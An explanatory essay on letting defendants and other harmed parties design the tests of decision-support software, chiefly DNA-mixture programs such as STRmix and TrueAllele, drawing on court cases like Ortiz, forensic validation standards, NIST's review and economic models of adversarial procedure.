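# Testing decision-support systems with inputs chosen by the people they can harm

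## What the proposal is and what it responds to

Adversarial performance evaluation is a way of testing decision-support systems. These are programs whose output a person or agency uses to make decisions about other people, such as whether to charge a suspect, pay a benefit or refuse insurance. The evidence that such a system works usually comes from the company that built it or the agency that uses it. In an adversarial performance evaluation, the person the output could harm chooses the test cases. In the full version, that person also chooses how to measure error and how much error is too much. Researchers developed the idea for DNA software in United States criminal courts, and a case from San Diego shows the problem it addresses.

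In January 2020, San Diego police stopped a car carrying Francisco Ortiz and three other people and found a handgun. Federal prosecutors charged Ortiz with possessing it as a felon. The police crime laboratory swabbed the gun and found a mixture of DNA from several people. Adam Dutra, an analyst there, judged that five people had contributed and ran the data through a program called STRmix. The program calculated that the DNA profile on the gun was 542 million times more probable if Ortiz had contributed to it than if he had not.

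The laboratory had tested STRmix only on mixtures of up to five people, and its technical manual classed six-person samples as unsuitable for comparison. Dan Krane, the defence's expert, saw signs of at least six contributors in the same data. Dutra thought five was the best estimate but testified that he could not rule out six. According to the court's order, published by FindLaw as *United States of America v. Francisco Ortiz* (2024), two of the car's occupants were mother and daughter. Relatives share DNA, which makes a mixture look as if fewer people contributed, and nobody had told Dutra that relatives had been in the car.

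Prosecutors answered that a miscount would hardly matter. In the laboratory's own study, counting too few contributors had wrongly linked people to five-person mixtures only at low figures, none above 539, far below 542 million. Judge Gonzalo Curiel replied that none of the studies before the court had examined a miscount in a six-person mixture, and he excluded the evidence. Ortiz may still have handled the gun. The court had no measurement of how often, and how strongly, STRmix links a non-contributor to a six-person mixture that an analyst has mistaken for a five-person mixture.

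Other courts have encountered the same mismatch. In *United States v. Tyler Scott Johnston* (2025), in which the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers filed a brief, the court excluded DNA evidence from a comforter that six biological relatives had used. Forensic Resource Counsel's *State v. Porter Memorandum and Order (MN 2025)* (2025) concerns a DNA mixture said to come from five people, which was beyond what the laboratory had validated.

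*Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (Abebe, Hardt and colleagues, 2022) proposes that the defence should be able to obtain such a measurement using tests it designs. The team, five computer scientists and a legal scholar, call the procedure robust adversarial testing. The defence chooses kinds of input that resemble the evidence in the case. If the trace probably came from more than three people and held very little DNA, the defence might choose other mixtures with more than three contributors and similarly little DNA. The defence also chooses the measure, such as how often the program wrongly links someone to a sample, and the level at which the program fails. The program has to perform acceptably on every kind of input chosen, a rule the team define formally.

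The proposal responds to gaps in the law and in technical standards. The US Constitution gives defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them, but courts and scholars disagree about how that right applies to the output of software. No technical standard set out how a defence lawyer could challenge a program. Existing accuracy studies did not fill the gap because their designers chose the test cases, which might not resemble the case in court. The team think the same approach could work for other statistical software, including gunshot detectors, face matching and the risk scores that judges consult at bail hearings.

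Which inputs are worth testing depends on the defendant. In the New York prosecution of Mayer Herskovic, a Hasidic man from Williamsburg, a program called the Forensic Statistical Tool calculated that the DNA evidence, a two-person mixture, was 133 times more likely if he had contributed to it than if he had not. According to the court opinion on FindLaw, the calculation relied on a Caucasian population and did not account for the genetic history of the Hasidic community. In a poster on their proposal, Abebe and colleagues suggest testing the program in a case like this on three sets of two-person mixtures: some as degraded as if they had lain outdoors for six days, some containing 95 to 105 picograms of DNA (a picogram is a trillionth of a gram), and some from the Hasidic population of Williamsburg. The program might be considered to fail the test if it wrongly included people more than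 10% of the time.

Disputes of this sort usually involve four roles. The developer builds the system. The operator, such as the San Diego laboratory, uses it on cases. The harmed party is the person who stands to lose if the output is used against them, or whoever represents that person. The term does not imply innocence, so Ortiz was a harmed party whether or not STRmix was right about him. The fact-finder is the judge, jury or official who must decide how far to rely on the output. One organisation can fill two of these roles. In *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson* (Bove, 2026), a federal appeals case, the company Cybergenetics had both developed the program TrueAllele and run it for the Pennsylvania police.

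### How DNA-mixture software produces its number

STRmix and TrueAllele are the two leading probabilistic genotyping programs, which estimate how strongly a DNA mixture points to a given person. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) reports that, according to STRmix's makers, 91 forensic laboratories in the United States and 29 elsewhere used the program by March 2025, and it had figured in over 690,000 criminal cases.

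The work starts in the laboratory, where staff extract DNA from the crime-scene sample, copy a limited number of sites at which people differ, and measure the copies. Each site is a locus, and the variants that occur there are alleles. A person has at most two alleles at a locus, one from each parent. The measurements produce a chart on which alleles appear as peaks. A peak's position identifies the allele, and its height roughly follows the amount of DNA. Staff also prepare a reference profile from a sample of the suspect's DNA.

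The analyst then estimates how many people contributed to the crime-scene sample, mainly by counting the peaks at a locus and dividing by two, so six peaks imply at least three people. The count can be too high because copying the DNA creates small false peaks, called stutter. It can be too low because alleles present in tiny amounts may not register, and two people who share an allele produce one peak between them. In Ortiz's case, Krane counted twelve peaks at several loci, which implies at least six people. Dutra attributed two of those peaks to artefacts, leaving ten and hence five people. The order on FindLaw cites a study by STRmix's developers in which analysts from 31 laboratories miscounted 64% of five-person mixtures and all of the six-person ones.

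Once the analyst has entered a number of contributors, N, the program searches for combinations of N genetic profiles that could have produced the peaks. The more sophisticated programs weight each combination by how well it accounts for the heights as well as the positions of the peaks, with allowance for stutter and missing alleles. The program then compares two hypotheses. Under H1 the suspect and N − 1 unknown, unrelated people contributed to the sample. Under H2 the contributors were N unknown, unrelated people. Butler, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *DNA Mixture Interpretation*, a review for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), give the resulting likelihood ratio as

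LR = Pr(E | H1, I) / Pr(E | H2, I)

where E is the DNA evidence and I stands for background information and the assumptions of the model. A ratio above 1 favours H1 and a ratio below 1 favours H2.

To get the odds that the suspect contributed, a fact-finder has to multiply the ratio by the odds that the rest of the evidence supports. If the other evidence puts the odds at 1 to 10,000, a ratio of 133 raises them only to about 1 to 75, while a ratio of 542 million raises them to 54,200 to 1. Treating the ratio as the odds themselves is a common error, which lawyers and statisticians call the prosecutor's fallacy.

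The likelihood ratio depends on the developer's model, the analyst's threshold for counting something as a peak, the number of contributors, the pair of hypotheses, and the laboratory's population database, so it is not a physical measurement like a weight. Butler and colleagues retell a textbook exercise in which the same data from two loci gave a ratio of 4,143 when the analyst assumed that the victim's DNA was present, and 8 when the alternative source was the suspect's untested brother. They conclude that there is "no single, true likelihood ratio" for any given sample.

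### Errors, averages and known answers

No correct ratio exists to compare with the program's result, so testers mix DNA from known people in a laboratory and check whether the program points to the right ones. The contributors' identities are the ground truth, which casework does not supply because nobody can be sure who touched the gun.

A false inclusion is an output that links a person to a sample to which they did not contribute. A false exclusion is an output that counts against a true contributor, typically a ratio below 1. Defendants mostly have reason to fear false inclusions, though a false exclusion can also hurt them if it counts against someone whose presence would support their account. Testers can look for false inclusions by comparing a mixture with the profiles of people known to be absent from it. A prosecution filing from New Jersey Courts (2025) quotes John Buckleton,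 one of STRmix's developers, as saying that over 9 billion of these comparisons have been made. The total does not show how many of them involved mixtures like the one on Ortiz's gun.

The same difficulty affects any average error rate, the share of wrong answers across all test cases. Abebe and colleagues imagine a program that is right about 99% of DNA mixtures and always wrong about the remaining 1%. Despite its low average error rate, it would give the wrong answer for every defendant whose sample falls in the 1%. Real error rates also vary with the sample. In one case, an expert opposing TrueAllele used a published study to claim that the program wrongly excluded 60% of people who had contributed 1–5% of the DNA in a mixture, and 18% of those who had contributed 5–10%. Cybergenetics replied that the figures for the version used in the case would be 35% and 0%.

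The company mainly objected that an error rate means little without the size of the ratio, because misleading results become rarer as ratios become more extreme. In Anderson's case TrueAllele gave a ratio of 11.5 trillion. The program's overall false-inclusion rate in a study with Virginia's forensic laboratory was 0.005%, but the founder of Cybergenetics estimated the chance of error at Anderson's ratio at about one in 146 trillion. The objection is reasonable, since a misleading ratio of 539 is much more likely than one of 542 million. But it holds only where the program's statistical model suits the mixture in question, and a harmed party who doubts that needs a test on mixtures of that kind.

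### Where testing enters a criminal case

In the adversarial criminal procedure of the United States, police and prosecutors gather evidence of guilt, defence lawyers look for weaknesses in it, and a judge or jury decides. Abebe and colleagues stress that only defence lawyers have a duty to attack the prosecution's evidence, so a flaw they have no means of finding is likely to stay hidden. Test results can matter first in plea negotiations, when the defendant needs to know how strong the evidence is before deciding whether to plead guilty. They can also matter at an admissibility hearing, where a judge decides whether evidence is reliable enough for a jury to hear and may consider a known error rate. At trial, the defence can show the jury the program's weaknesses, and the jury decides how much weight to give the output. Many defendants never reach trial. Anderson lost his admissibility challenge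 and then pleaded guilty, keeping only the right to appeal, so no jury heard his experts' criticisms of TrueAllele.

### Practices that resemble it

In an adversarial performance evaluation based on the Ortiz evidence, the defence might choose six-person mixtures of known make-up, some including a mother and daughter, each with about as little DNA as the swab from the gun. An analyst would run them through STRmix as if each had five contributors. The testers would then count how often the program linked a non-contributor to a mixture, and record the likelihood ratio each time.

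Red teaming also sets out to make a system fail, but the developer commissions it. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) describes human and automated adversarial testing as one way to probe what an AI system can do, in a type of evaluation that often guides further development. STRmix's makers could hire geneticists to attack their program. The geneticists might try badly degraded samples or ten-person mixtures, and the company would decide what to fix and what to publish. Nobody involved would have a particular reason to consider the San Diego case of a mother, a daughter and a gun. Defence lawyers do similar work, and Abebe and colleagues liken them to white-hat hackers, who break into computer systems to expose their weaknesses, but the lawyers answer to the defendant.

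A neutral auditor has no client in the dispute. In the NIST review, for example, six authors examined the published evidence on DNA mixtures across the whole field, and they state in a disclaimer that they intend no criticism of any past, pending or future legal proceedings. Such reviewers might well urge laboratories to study six-person mixtures, but they would not examine the gun swab on Ortiz's behalf. Abebe and colleagues consider neutral oversight essential but think it is poorly placed to run a defendant's stress tests. Calling a test an "audit" does not mean it is neutral, since Jin and colleagues apply the word even to a laboratory's own validation study, the accuracy test it runs before using the software on cases.

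Source code review means reading the program's text. A reviewer of STRmix might find a programming mistake or confirm that the code faithfully carries out the published model. Neither result would give the rate of false inclusions on six-person mixtures, because a faithfully coded model can still be a poor fit for those mixtures. Running the program on such mixtures would give the rate without anyone reading the code, though it might not reveal the cause of the errors. Anderson's lawyers asked for TrueAllele's source code and did not get it, but Bove notes that the government had offered them a computer running the program and about 27,000 DNA profiles from a university laboratory.

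"Adversarial" has another meaning in machine learning, where an adversarial example is an input that someone has altered very slightly to change a program's output. With the Ortiz data, this would mean slightly changing the heights of a few peaks until the ratio fell sharply. If this worked, it would prove the program fragile, but possibly only on a chart that no real sample would produce. Abebe and colleagues instead draw on related research into how a model's accuracy changes when it is used on a different population of cases. Their test inputs for Ortiz would be ordinary, unaltered six-person mixtures.

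## What studies by developers and operators leave untested

Developers test DNA programs before selling them, and each US laboratory must then run its own validation study. That study should establish an operational range, meaning the kinds of sample on which the program has performed acceptably with that laboratory's staff and equipment. San Diego's limit of five contributors was part of such a range.

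In 2020 the standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published ASB 018, which sets requirements for these studies. Laboratories cite the standard to persuade judges, sometimes successfully. The trial court in Anderson's case concluded that TrueAllele complied with the relevant standards, including the board's, and counted this in favour of admitting the evidence. To find out how much a study has to do to comply, Jin and colleagues examined five validation reports, dated 2016 to 2024 and running to over 280 pages. All five could count as compliant, yet all fell well short of the aims they drew from the standard and its accompanying factsheet.

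### How the five reports could comply

The reports all concern STRmix and came from a voluntary repository run by the American Society of Crime Laboratory Directors. New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner produced two. The Colorado Bureau of Investigation, the Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office and the Maryland State Police produced the others.

To judge compliance, the team took every relevant requirement in ASB 018 that contained the word "shall" and turned most of them into questions about the reports. Where the wording was ambiguous, they chose the most permissive reading. For example, the standard requires "sufficient studies" of the variability in DNA testing without defining "sufficient", so the team accepted a test on two samples. It also requires test samples that represent the casework a laboratory intends to analyse. No laboratory had stated what that casework was, so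 the team accepted a general claim that the program was fit for its intended purpose.

This method shows what the standard's wording allows, but not how an accreditation assessor would apply it, and a strict assessor might reject some of the reports. Only Maryland's laboratory claimed to comply. Three of the studies were finished before the standard existed, which Jin and colleagues take as a sign that laboratories had to change little to meet it.

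The sample is also small. The team estimate that about 100 such reports exist for STRmix in the United States. They think their findings may extend to other reports, because laboratories rely on the same guidelines and on a reporting template from STRmix's developers, but they warn against assuming so. Two of the five authors, Dan Krane and Nathaniel Adams, often testify as expert witnesses about this kind of software, and Krane testified for Ortiz. Jin and Abebe helped write the proposal for adversarial testing. The team disclose the court work, and anyone can check their account against the published reports.

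### From the choice of samples to the final report

Jin and colleagues divided a validation study into five stages: deciding what to test, defining acceptable performance, measuring it, judging the results and reporting them. They found gaps between aims and practice at every stage.

The team read ASB 018 as intended to cover the analyst's decisions as well as the program. But when the Palm Beach and Maryland laboratories measured how well STRmix distinguished contributors from non-contributors, they gave it the true number of contributors, which no analyst has in a real case. Their tests therefore left out errors in estimating that number. In New York's 2021 study, which used estimates, analysts put the number too low for 25 of 40 five-person samples. The laboratory connected these undercounts with false exclusions, which usually favour the defendant, so the figure does not show that undercounting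 implicates innocent people.

The New York laboratory also reported false exclusions. It expected a trained analyst to notice and correct them because the program's intermediate results looked odd, but it did not test whether analysts noticed.

Laboratories mostly chose test mixtures for convenience, without first working out which kinds of sample they saw in casework. Relatives' DNA is often mixed together in real cases, and Colorado and Maryland prepared mixtures specifically to include relatives. Palm Beach and New York said only that their mixtures had varying amounts of allele sharing, which is true of almost any set of mixtures because unrelated people share some alleles by chance.

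| Laboratory | STRmix version | Year | Number of contributors entered | Mixtures made to include relatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | 2.4 | 2016 | Estimated | None described |
| Colorado | 2.5 | 2018 | Estimated | Yes |
| Palm Beach County | 2.6.2 | 2019 | True number | None described |
| New York City | 2.7 | 2021 | Estimated | None described |
| Maryland | 2.9.1 | 2024 | True number | Yes |

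Only Colorado's study used both estimated numbers and purpose-made mixtures of relatives, the combination that mattered in Ortiz's case.

The laboratories rarely stated beforehand what results they would accept. Maryland found false-inclusion rates of up to 1.3% and false-exclusion rates of up to 16%, and concluded that STRmix had performed "as expected", without having said what it expected. A false-inclusion rate of 1.3% is low, and well below the 10% limit suggested for a case like Herskovic's, but a laboratory that sets no limit in advance can describe almost any result as expected.

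The laboratories often did not test difficult samples. To study degraded DNA, New York's 2016 team artificially degraded one sample from one person and looked only at that person's ratio, so the experiment could not have revealed a false inclusion. All five laboratories tested accuracy only on single-person samples, although the standard also allows simple two-person mixtures. Accuracy here means agreement with a ratio calculated by hand or by other software. The number of samples varied widely, and no laboratory explained why its number was enough. New York's 2021 study measured false inclusions and exclusions on 169 two-person and 40 five-person mixtures, while Maryland used 30 two-person and 17 five-person mixtures. New York used eight samples to test whether repeated runs gave similar ratios, and Maryland used one.

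When errors appeared, the laboratories tended to explain them away. New York's 2016 report described its false inclusions as "not a failure of STRmix". That description has some basis, because a non-contributor may happen to share so many alleles with the real contributors that even a perfect calculation would favour inclusion. But a chance match can harm a defendant as much as a programming mistake can, so a laboratory needs to know which kinds of sample produce many chance matches.

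None of the five laboratories ruled out any kind of sample because of the errors it found. Some set a band of ratios that they would report as inconclusive, such as 0.001 to 1,000 in New York's 2021 study. That rule would have covered every false inclusion that prosecutors cited from San Diego's study of undercounted mixtures, but it gives no protection against a much larger false ratio. Jin and colleagues consider such ratios a particular risk when a non-contributor shares many alleles with a contributor. Colorado's report only advised analysts to "exhibit caution" in situations that had produced false exclusions. Laboratories may set limits elsewhere, as San Diego did in its technical manual, so a validation report without limits does not prove that analysts work without any.

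The final reports also left out information that outsiders would need to check them. New York's 2016 report stated that non-contributors had received ratios at or near zero. Its graphs show several false inclusions, but the laboratory did not give their exact ratios. Other reports gave the amounts of DNA tested but not the proportion each person had contributed.

Jin and colleagues trace much of this to the wording of ASB 018. Laboratories must "address" accuracy and error under one clause and "consider" the effect of a wrong number of contributors under another. A laboratory can therefore satisfy both clauses by measuring error with the right number, then entering a wrong number in a separate experiment and noting whether the ratios rise or fall. It does not have to measure how often a wrong number leads to a false inclusion. In Ortiz's case, that measurement was missing for six-person mixtures.

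### Who runs the studies and writes them up

ASB 018 does not clearly require a laboratory to do its own testing. ESR, the New Zealand institute that sells STRmix, submitted the summary and data files for Colorado's report, according to the memo that opens it. ESR's copyright notice appears on that report and on New York's 2016 report. If ESR's staff estimated the numbers of contributors, the results show how well the developer's experts use STRmix, and the laboratory's own analysts might do better or worse.

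Developers are commonly involved in validating their own software. *Summarized Information from Publicly Accessible Validation Studies, Proficiency Test Results* (Butler, 2024), a supplement to the NIST review, lists 20 validation summaries from 16 US laboratories, 19 for STRmix and one for TrueAllele. ESR, which co-developed STRmix, performed and wrote up ten of them.

Developers also write many of the studies in scientific journals. Abebe and colleagues found that Mark Perlin, the head of Cybergenetics, co-wrote seven of the eight TrueAllele studies that NIST had listed. In the eighth, the authors thanked Perlin and two company employees for their guidance.

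Developers know their programs well, but when they run the studies, the people choosing the samples often have a stake in the outcome. This does not make their results false. Some studies are independent. In one, NIST researchers ran STRmix and another program, EuroForMix, on 428 mixtures from a public collection and released the individual ratios, which allowed STRmix developer John Buckleton and several colleagues to question the settings NIST had chosen. Outsiders could not examine most laboratories' validation studies in this way, because the individual ratios are not public.

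### What the public record leaves out

The NIST review set out to judge the reliability of DNA-mixture interpretation from public data. When NIST released a draft in 2021, it announced that there was not enough public data for an independent assessment. In the final version, from December 2024, Butler and colleagues repeat this finding, but they also conclude that better data would not produce a single verdict on reliability, because there is no true likelihood ratio to check results against. They consider it inappropriate to apply any overall statement about reliability to a particular case. Anyone assessing a case needs results from known samples of similar complexity.

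The main influences on error in interpreting a DNA mixture include the number of contributors, the amount and condition of each person's DNA, the proportions in the mixture and the number of alleles the contributors share. Few laboratories publish validation data, and those that do rarely give the contributors' profiles or say how many alleles they shared. A reader who sees a surprising likelihood ratio therefore cannot tell whether shared alleles caused it.

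Only three of the 20 summaries in the table in Butler's supplement identify mixtures of relatives. They come from Colorado, Oregon and Jefferson County in Colorado. San Diego's entry covers an early version of STRmix and lists 12 five-person samples. Each sample had either equal shares of DNA from all five people or 60% from one person and 10% from each of the other four, and the laboratory did not state the amounts of DNA. The table does not cover the checks of newer versions that San Diego later published.

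Butler and colleagues list 14 items that would let an outsider assess a study. The items include the true number of contributors, the number the analyst entered, the condition of the DNA and the ratio for each comparison. The team cautions that missing details do not mean a study was badly done.

Accreditation does little to address this problem. Outside auditors check whether a laboratory has carried out and documented each type of validation study. According to the NIST team, audits have no way to assess how reliably the method performed. Several laboratories responded to the draft review by inviting the team to examine their data privately. The team declined because everyone else would then have had to trust NIST instead of the laboratories.

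### The case for current practice

Supporters of current practice can cite many tests. Butler lists 72 published studies covering at least 20 programs, and 34 of the studies involve STRmix. The largest pooled 2,825 mixtures from 31 laboratories, which supplied the apparent number of contributors to each mixture and the contributors' true profiles. Developers have also studied relatives. ESR has released data from a study of mixtures from a mother, father and child, including over 800,000 ratios for simulated non-contributors.

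Measured error is often low. False inclusions were rare in both the Virginia study of TrueAllele and Maryland's study of STRmix. Analysts also do well in proficiency tests, in which an outside body sends them samples with known answers. However, most of these samples have been simple two-person mixtures with plenty of DNA.

Different laboratories and programs usually agree, too. Butler and colleagues describe a study in which three laboratories ran STRmix on the same 265 profiles with the same inputs. More than 92% of the ratios differed by less than a factor of ten. Another study compared STRmix with TrueAllele 152 times. The programs' ratios were within a factor of 100 of each other only about half the time, but the difference was large enough to affect the conclusion in just 9% of comparisons.

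In theory, a sound program should give a ratio closer to 1 when a sample contains little information, which makes the result less useful but not misleading. Slooten, a researcher at the Netherlands Forensic Institute, argued in 2021 that even a worse model "will never produce strong evidence for many non-contributors".

No laboratory could test every kind of DNA mixture. Five levels each of number of contributors, amount of DNA, proportions, degradation and relatedness would make 3,125 combinations, and testing just one mixture for each would take more mixtures than the largest published study used. Laboratories can reduce the number of tests by using harder samples than they expect to receive. Butler and colleagues accept that good results on mixtures with more people, less DNA or worse degradation can support confidence in an easier case. They also call probabilistic genotyping the best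 available tool for interpreting DNA mixtures, provided that validation data from similarly complex samples support its use.

This is a good case for using the programs on the kinds of sample that laboratories have tested heavily, but a much weaker one for using them on a sample like the one from Ortiz's gun. Only 65 of the 2,825 pooled mixtures had six contributors. One TrueAllele study tested mixtures with up to ten contributors, but only two mixtures for each number of contributors. Testing harder samples does not help when the evidence is harder than any sample the laboratory has tested.

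Agreement between programs also weakens when a contributor left little DNA. For a degraded minor contributor to one four-person mixture, STRmix's result favoured inclusion by more than a million to one, while TrueAllele's favoured exclusion by more than ten million to one. In a recent proficiency test on a four-person mixture with missing alleles, participants estimated between three and five contributors. Their likelihood ratios ranged from about 100 to 10<sup>28</sup>, and they made seven false exclusions. Even when two programs agree, both may be wrong, for example because analysts gave them the same wrong number of contributors. Slooten's argument concerns non-contributors in general and does not establish what happens to the few who share many alleles with someone in the mixture.

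Cost is a sound objection to testing all 3,125 combinations in advance. But a court considering a particular sample needs results only for that sample's combination, and perhaps for a few close to it.

### Bias audits of hiring software in New York

Similar problems have arisen with automated hiring tools, for which New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits. Jin and colleagues compare their own findings with research on those audits, which suggests that an audit can satisfy the law and still give an incomplete picture of a tool's bias, much as a validation study can satisfy ASB 018 without measuring the errors that matter in a case. Khoa Lam and colleagues, who have carried out audits under the law, argue that an audit requirement should describe conditions that auditors can observe and verify. Lara Groves and colleagues want clearer rules about who counts as an independent auditor.

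According to Lucas Wright and colleagues, companies also have considerable freedom to decide whether the law covers their software. The researchers call it "null compliance" when there is too little public information to show whether a company has complied. A job applicant who finds no published audit may be unable to tell whether the employer has broken the law or has decided that it does not apply.

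## Why give the choice to the harmed party

Stricter standards and fuller publication could close many of these gaps while leaving developers and operators to choose the test inputs. Giving that choice to the person the output could harm needs a further argument, which has five premises:

1. A measured error rate depends on the inputs the tester chose.
2. The people who choose the inputs now either gain from a good result or choose for convenience.
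3. The harmed party has the motive and the knowledge of the case to find relevant failures.
4. Those failures bear on what the fact-finder should believe about the output.
5. The fact-finder can allow for the harmed party's bias.

Abebe and colleagues draw mainly on legal practice and machine-learning research. Since at least the 1980s, economists have studied how far a decision-maker should rely on evidence from people who want a particular decision, which is a more general version of the problem. The economists' models support parts of the argument and show weaknesses in others.

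### The choice of inputs today

An average error rate depends on how many inputs of each kind the tester included. Suppose a program errs on 1% of two-person DNA mixtures and 20% of six-person mixtures. A study of 95 two-person mixtures and five six-person mixtures would give an error rate of about 2%, while a study with equal numbers of each would give 10.5%. Both averages would be correct, but they would be far below the 20% rate that applies to a defendant with a six-person sample.

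The accuracy of other tools also depends on their inputs. Abebe and colleagues give the example of a gunshot detector that is highly accurate in quiet surroundings but often wrong amid traffic, fireworks or construction noise. The choice of inputs would stop mattering only if a program erred equally often on all of them, and nobody could know that without testing it on varied inputs.

The evidence on current studies supports the second premise more strongly for convenience than for self-interest. Laboratories that picked mixtures for convenience were not necessarily trying to make STRmix look good. Developers profit from good results, but they also have a commercial reason to find serious faults before a court does, and STRmix's makers have studied mixtures of relatives. The commercial reason is weaker for a fault that affects only a few defendants.

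The argument holds even when the testers have no stake in the result, because independent scientists also have to choose test cases and may not choose any that resemble the sample in court.

### Motive and knowledge

A tester with no stake in the result may also search less hard. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, argued that a decision-maker can get information more easily from two partisans than from one neutral investigator. In their model, as described in *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003), a decision-maker can move in either of two opposite directions or keep the status quo. Evidence may exist for either move, and searching for each kind takes effort. Investigators cannot forge or conceal what they find. The decision-maker moves if the evidence all points one way, and keeps the status quo if there is evidence on both sides or on neither. Because nobody can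 verify the effort or the evidence well enough to base a contract on either, the investigators' pay depends only on the decision.

Suppose a single investigator can search on behalf of each of two sides, each search succeeds 40% of the time, and the investigator earns a bonus whenever the decision moves. One search earns the bonus 40% of the time. Doing both earns it 48% of the time, only eight percentage points more, because two successes cancel each other out. If searches succeeded 60% of the time, a second one would lower the chance of a bonus from 60% to 48%. Now suppose the decision-maker hires a separate advocate for each side and pays each only if their side prevails. At the 40% success rate, each advocate wins 24% of the time if both search, and an advocate who does not search never wins, so both have a good reason to search.

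In a criminal case, prosecutors already have a reason to look for evidence that the DNA program is right. The model suggests that someone else should have an equally strong reason to look for evidence that the program is wrong. But the model does not fit software testing perfectly, because a court can verify much of a tester's work by counting the mixtures and checking the results. It could therefore pay a neutral laboratory for the work, whatever the results. It would be much harder for the court to check how carefully the laboratory chose the mixtures. The model is therefore a better argument for letting the harmed party choose the tests than for letting them run the tests.

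Strong motives can also lead a tester to withhold results. In *Opinions as Incentives*, Che and Kartik (2009) studied an adviser who has the same goals as the decision-maker but starts with a different opinion about the facts. The more the two disagree, the more reason the adviser has to gather information, but the less of it the adviser reveals. A defence lawyer differs from a judge in goals as well as opinions, so the model applies only loosely. Still, a lawyer convinced that STRmix is wrong would probably search hard for failures and keep quiet about the tests it passed.

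The harmed party may also know things that someone running general tests on the software would not. Ortiz, unlike the analyst, could say who had been in the car, and Herskovic could tell his lawyers which community he came from. But an innocent defendant may know less about a sample than a guilty one, since a person who never touched a gun may have no idea who did. The developer also knows far more than any defendant about how the program behaves.

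Laboratory experiments suggest that how well a procedure uncovers facts depends heavily on who knows what. *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (Block, Parker and colleagues, 2010) compared adversarial procedure, in which the parties control the search for facts, with inquisitorial procedure, in which the judge does. Participants played two parties in a dispute and a referee who decided it. The party who deserved to lose knew a damaging fact. When nobody else had any hint of it (a "private" information structure), the inquisitorial procedure was better at revealing hidden facts and reaching accurate decisions. When the party who deserved to win had a clue to it (a "correlated" structure), the adversarial procedure was better.

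If only the developer knew that a program handled relatives badly, the situation would resemble the private structure, and defendants choosing tests blindly might never find the fault. Krane's count of twelve peaks gave Ortiz's lawyers a clue, so their situation was closer to the correlated structure. Participants in the experiments uncovered facts that someone in the room already knew, whereas a software test may reveal something nobody knew. Even so, the experiments suggest that the third premise is more plausible when the harmed party can see the program's documentation and earlier results.

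### What a test result is worth

An example with illustrative figures shows how much a failure or a pass should change a fact-finder's mind. Suppose that, before any test, the fact-finder thinks there is a 20% chance that a DNA program has a relevant weakness, meaning that it produces too many false inclusions on samples like the one in court. A neutral test on a broad range of mixtures would detect the weakness 10% of the time and would never fail a sound program. A test designed by the harmed party would detect it 70% of the time, but would also fail a sound program 10% of the time.

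Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance of a weakness after the program fails the harmed party's test:

Pr(weakness | failure) = (0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.64

The calculation is easier to follow with 1,000 similar cases, in 200 of which the program has the weakness.

| Test and result | Cases with the weakness | Cases without it | Chance of a weakness |
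|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral test, pass | 180 | 800 | 18% |
| Neutral test, failure | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| Harmed party's test, pass | 60 | 720 | 8% |
| Harmed party's test, failure | 140 | 80 | 64% |
| Harmed party's test with 50% false alarms, pass | 60 | 400 | 13% |
| Harmed party's test with 50% false alarms, failure | 140 | 400 | 26% |

Passing a test chosen by the harmed party is much more reassuring than passing a neutral one. The harmed party wants the program to fail and has a good chance of finding a weakness if there is one. A neutral test would probably miss it, so a pass barely changes the fact-finder's estimate of whether the program has a weakness.

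A weakness in the program reduces the weight its output deserves, though it does not show that the defendant is innocent. Suppose the program links true contributors to samples of this kind 90% of the time, and links non-contributors 0.1% of the time if it is sound or 10% of the time if it has the weakness. If we ignore the size of the likelihood ratio, an inclusion should multiply the odds that the defendant contributed by about 47 if the program passed a neutral test, about 104 if it passed the harmed party's test, and about 14 if it failed the harmed party's test. Prosecutors with a sound program could therefore benefit from letting the defence test it.

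These results depend heavily on how often the harmed party raises false alarms, so critics can reasonably worry that these tests will cast doubt on sound tools. At a false-alarm rate of 50%, the 1,000 cases would produce 400 failures by sound programs and only 140 by faulty ones. After a failure, a fact-finder who still believed the rate was 10% would put the chance of a weakness at 64% when it was 26%, and might discard good evidence against a guilty person. If the rate reached 70%, matching the detection rate, a failure would carry no information about whether a program was faulty.

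Prosecutors can limit the damage by examining the failures. If they exposed four-fifths of the 400 false alarms without dismissing any real weaknesses, 80 would remain, and the chance that a surviving failure pointed to a real weakness would return to 64%. Examining failures takes time and expertise, and some false alarms may be difficult to expose, particularly if the defence ran many tests and showed only the worst results.

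Unequal resources cause a different problem. A poorly funded defence might detect a real weakness only 10% of the time and raise a false alarm 10% of the time when there is none. The chance of a weakness would then stay at 20% whether the program passed or failed. A court that treated a pass as evidence from a demanding test would trust the program too much.

*The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting* (Demougin and Deffains, 2008) found that a given level of justice always costs society less under the adversarial procedure. It still concluded that the inquisitorial procedure might be better, because the state controls all the spending on investigation. Under the adversarial procedure, individual wealth limits that spending, which can lead to large inequalities. Public funding for defence tests would meet much of this objection, since defendants could choose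 the tests without paying for them, although they would still need experts to help them choose well.

### Allowing for the tester's bias

A fact-finder who knows what a witness wants can discount the evidence accordingly. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) examines how well this works when the parties can conceal information but cannot fake it. If the decision-maker understands the parties' motives and is well informed about the relevant facts, evidence from a single interested party may be enough. For example, a judge who knew that a laboratory had tested six-person mixtures but saw no results from those tests could infer that the results were bad.

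A decision-maker who lacks prior knowledge and strategic sophistication cannot generally rely on competition between the parties to bring out everything relevant. But competition reduces the need for both when the parties' interests are opposed enough, because one side will want to show what the other would like to hide. The interests of prosecution and defence usually are.

If fact-finders can correct for a defendant's bias, they should also be able to correct for a developer's, but the developer's own studies may still not be enough. Milgrom and Roberts consider parties who already have the information. In Ortiz's case the relevant measurement did not exist, and scepticism about the existing studies would not have supplied it. The main benefit of giving the choice to the harmed party is that someone runs the missing test.

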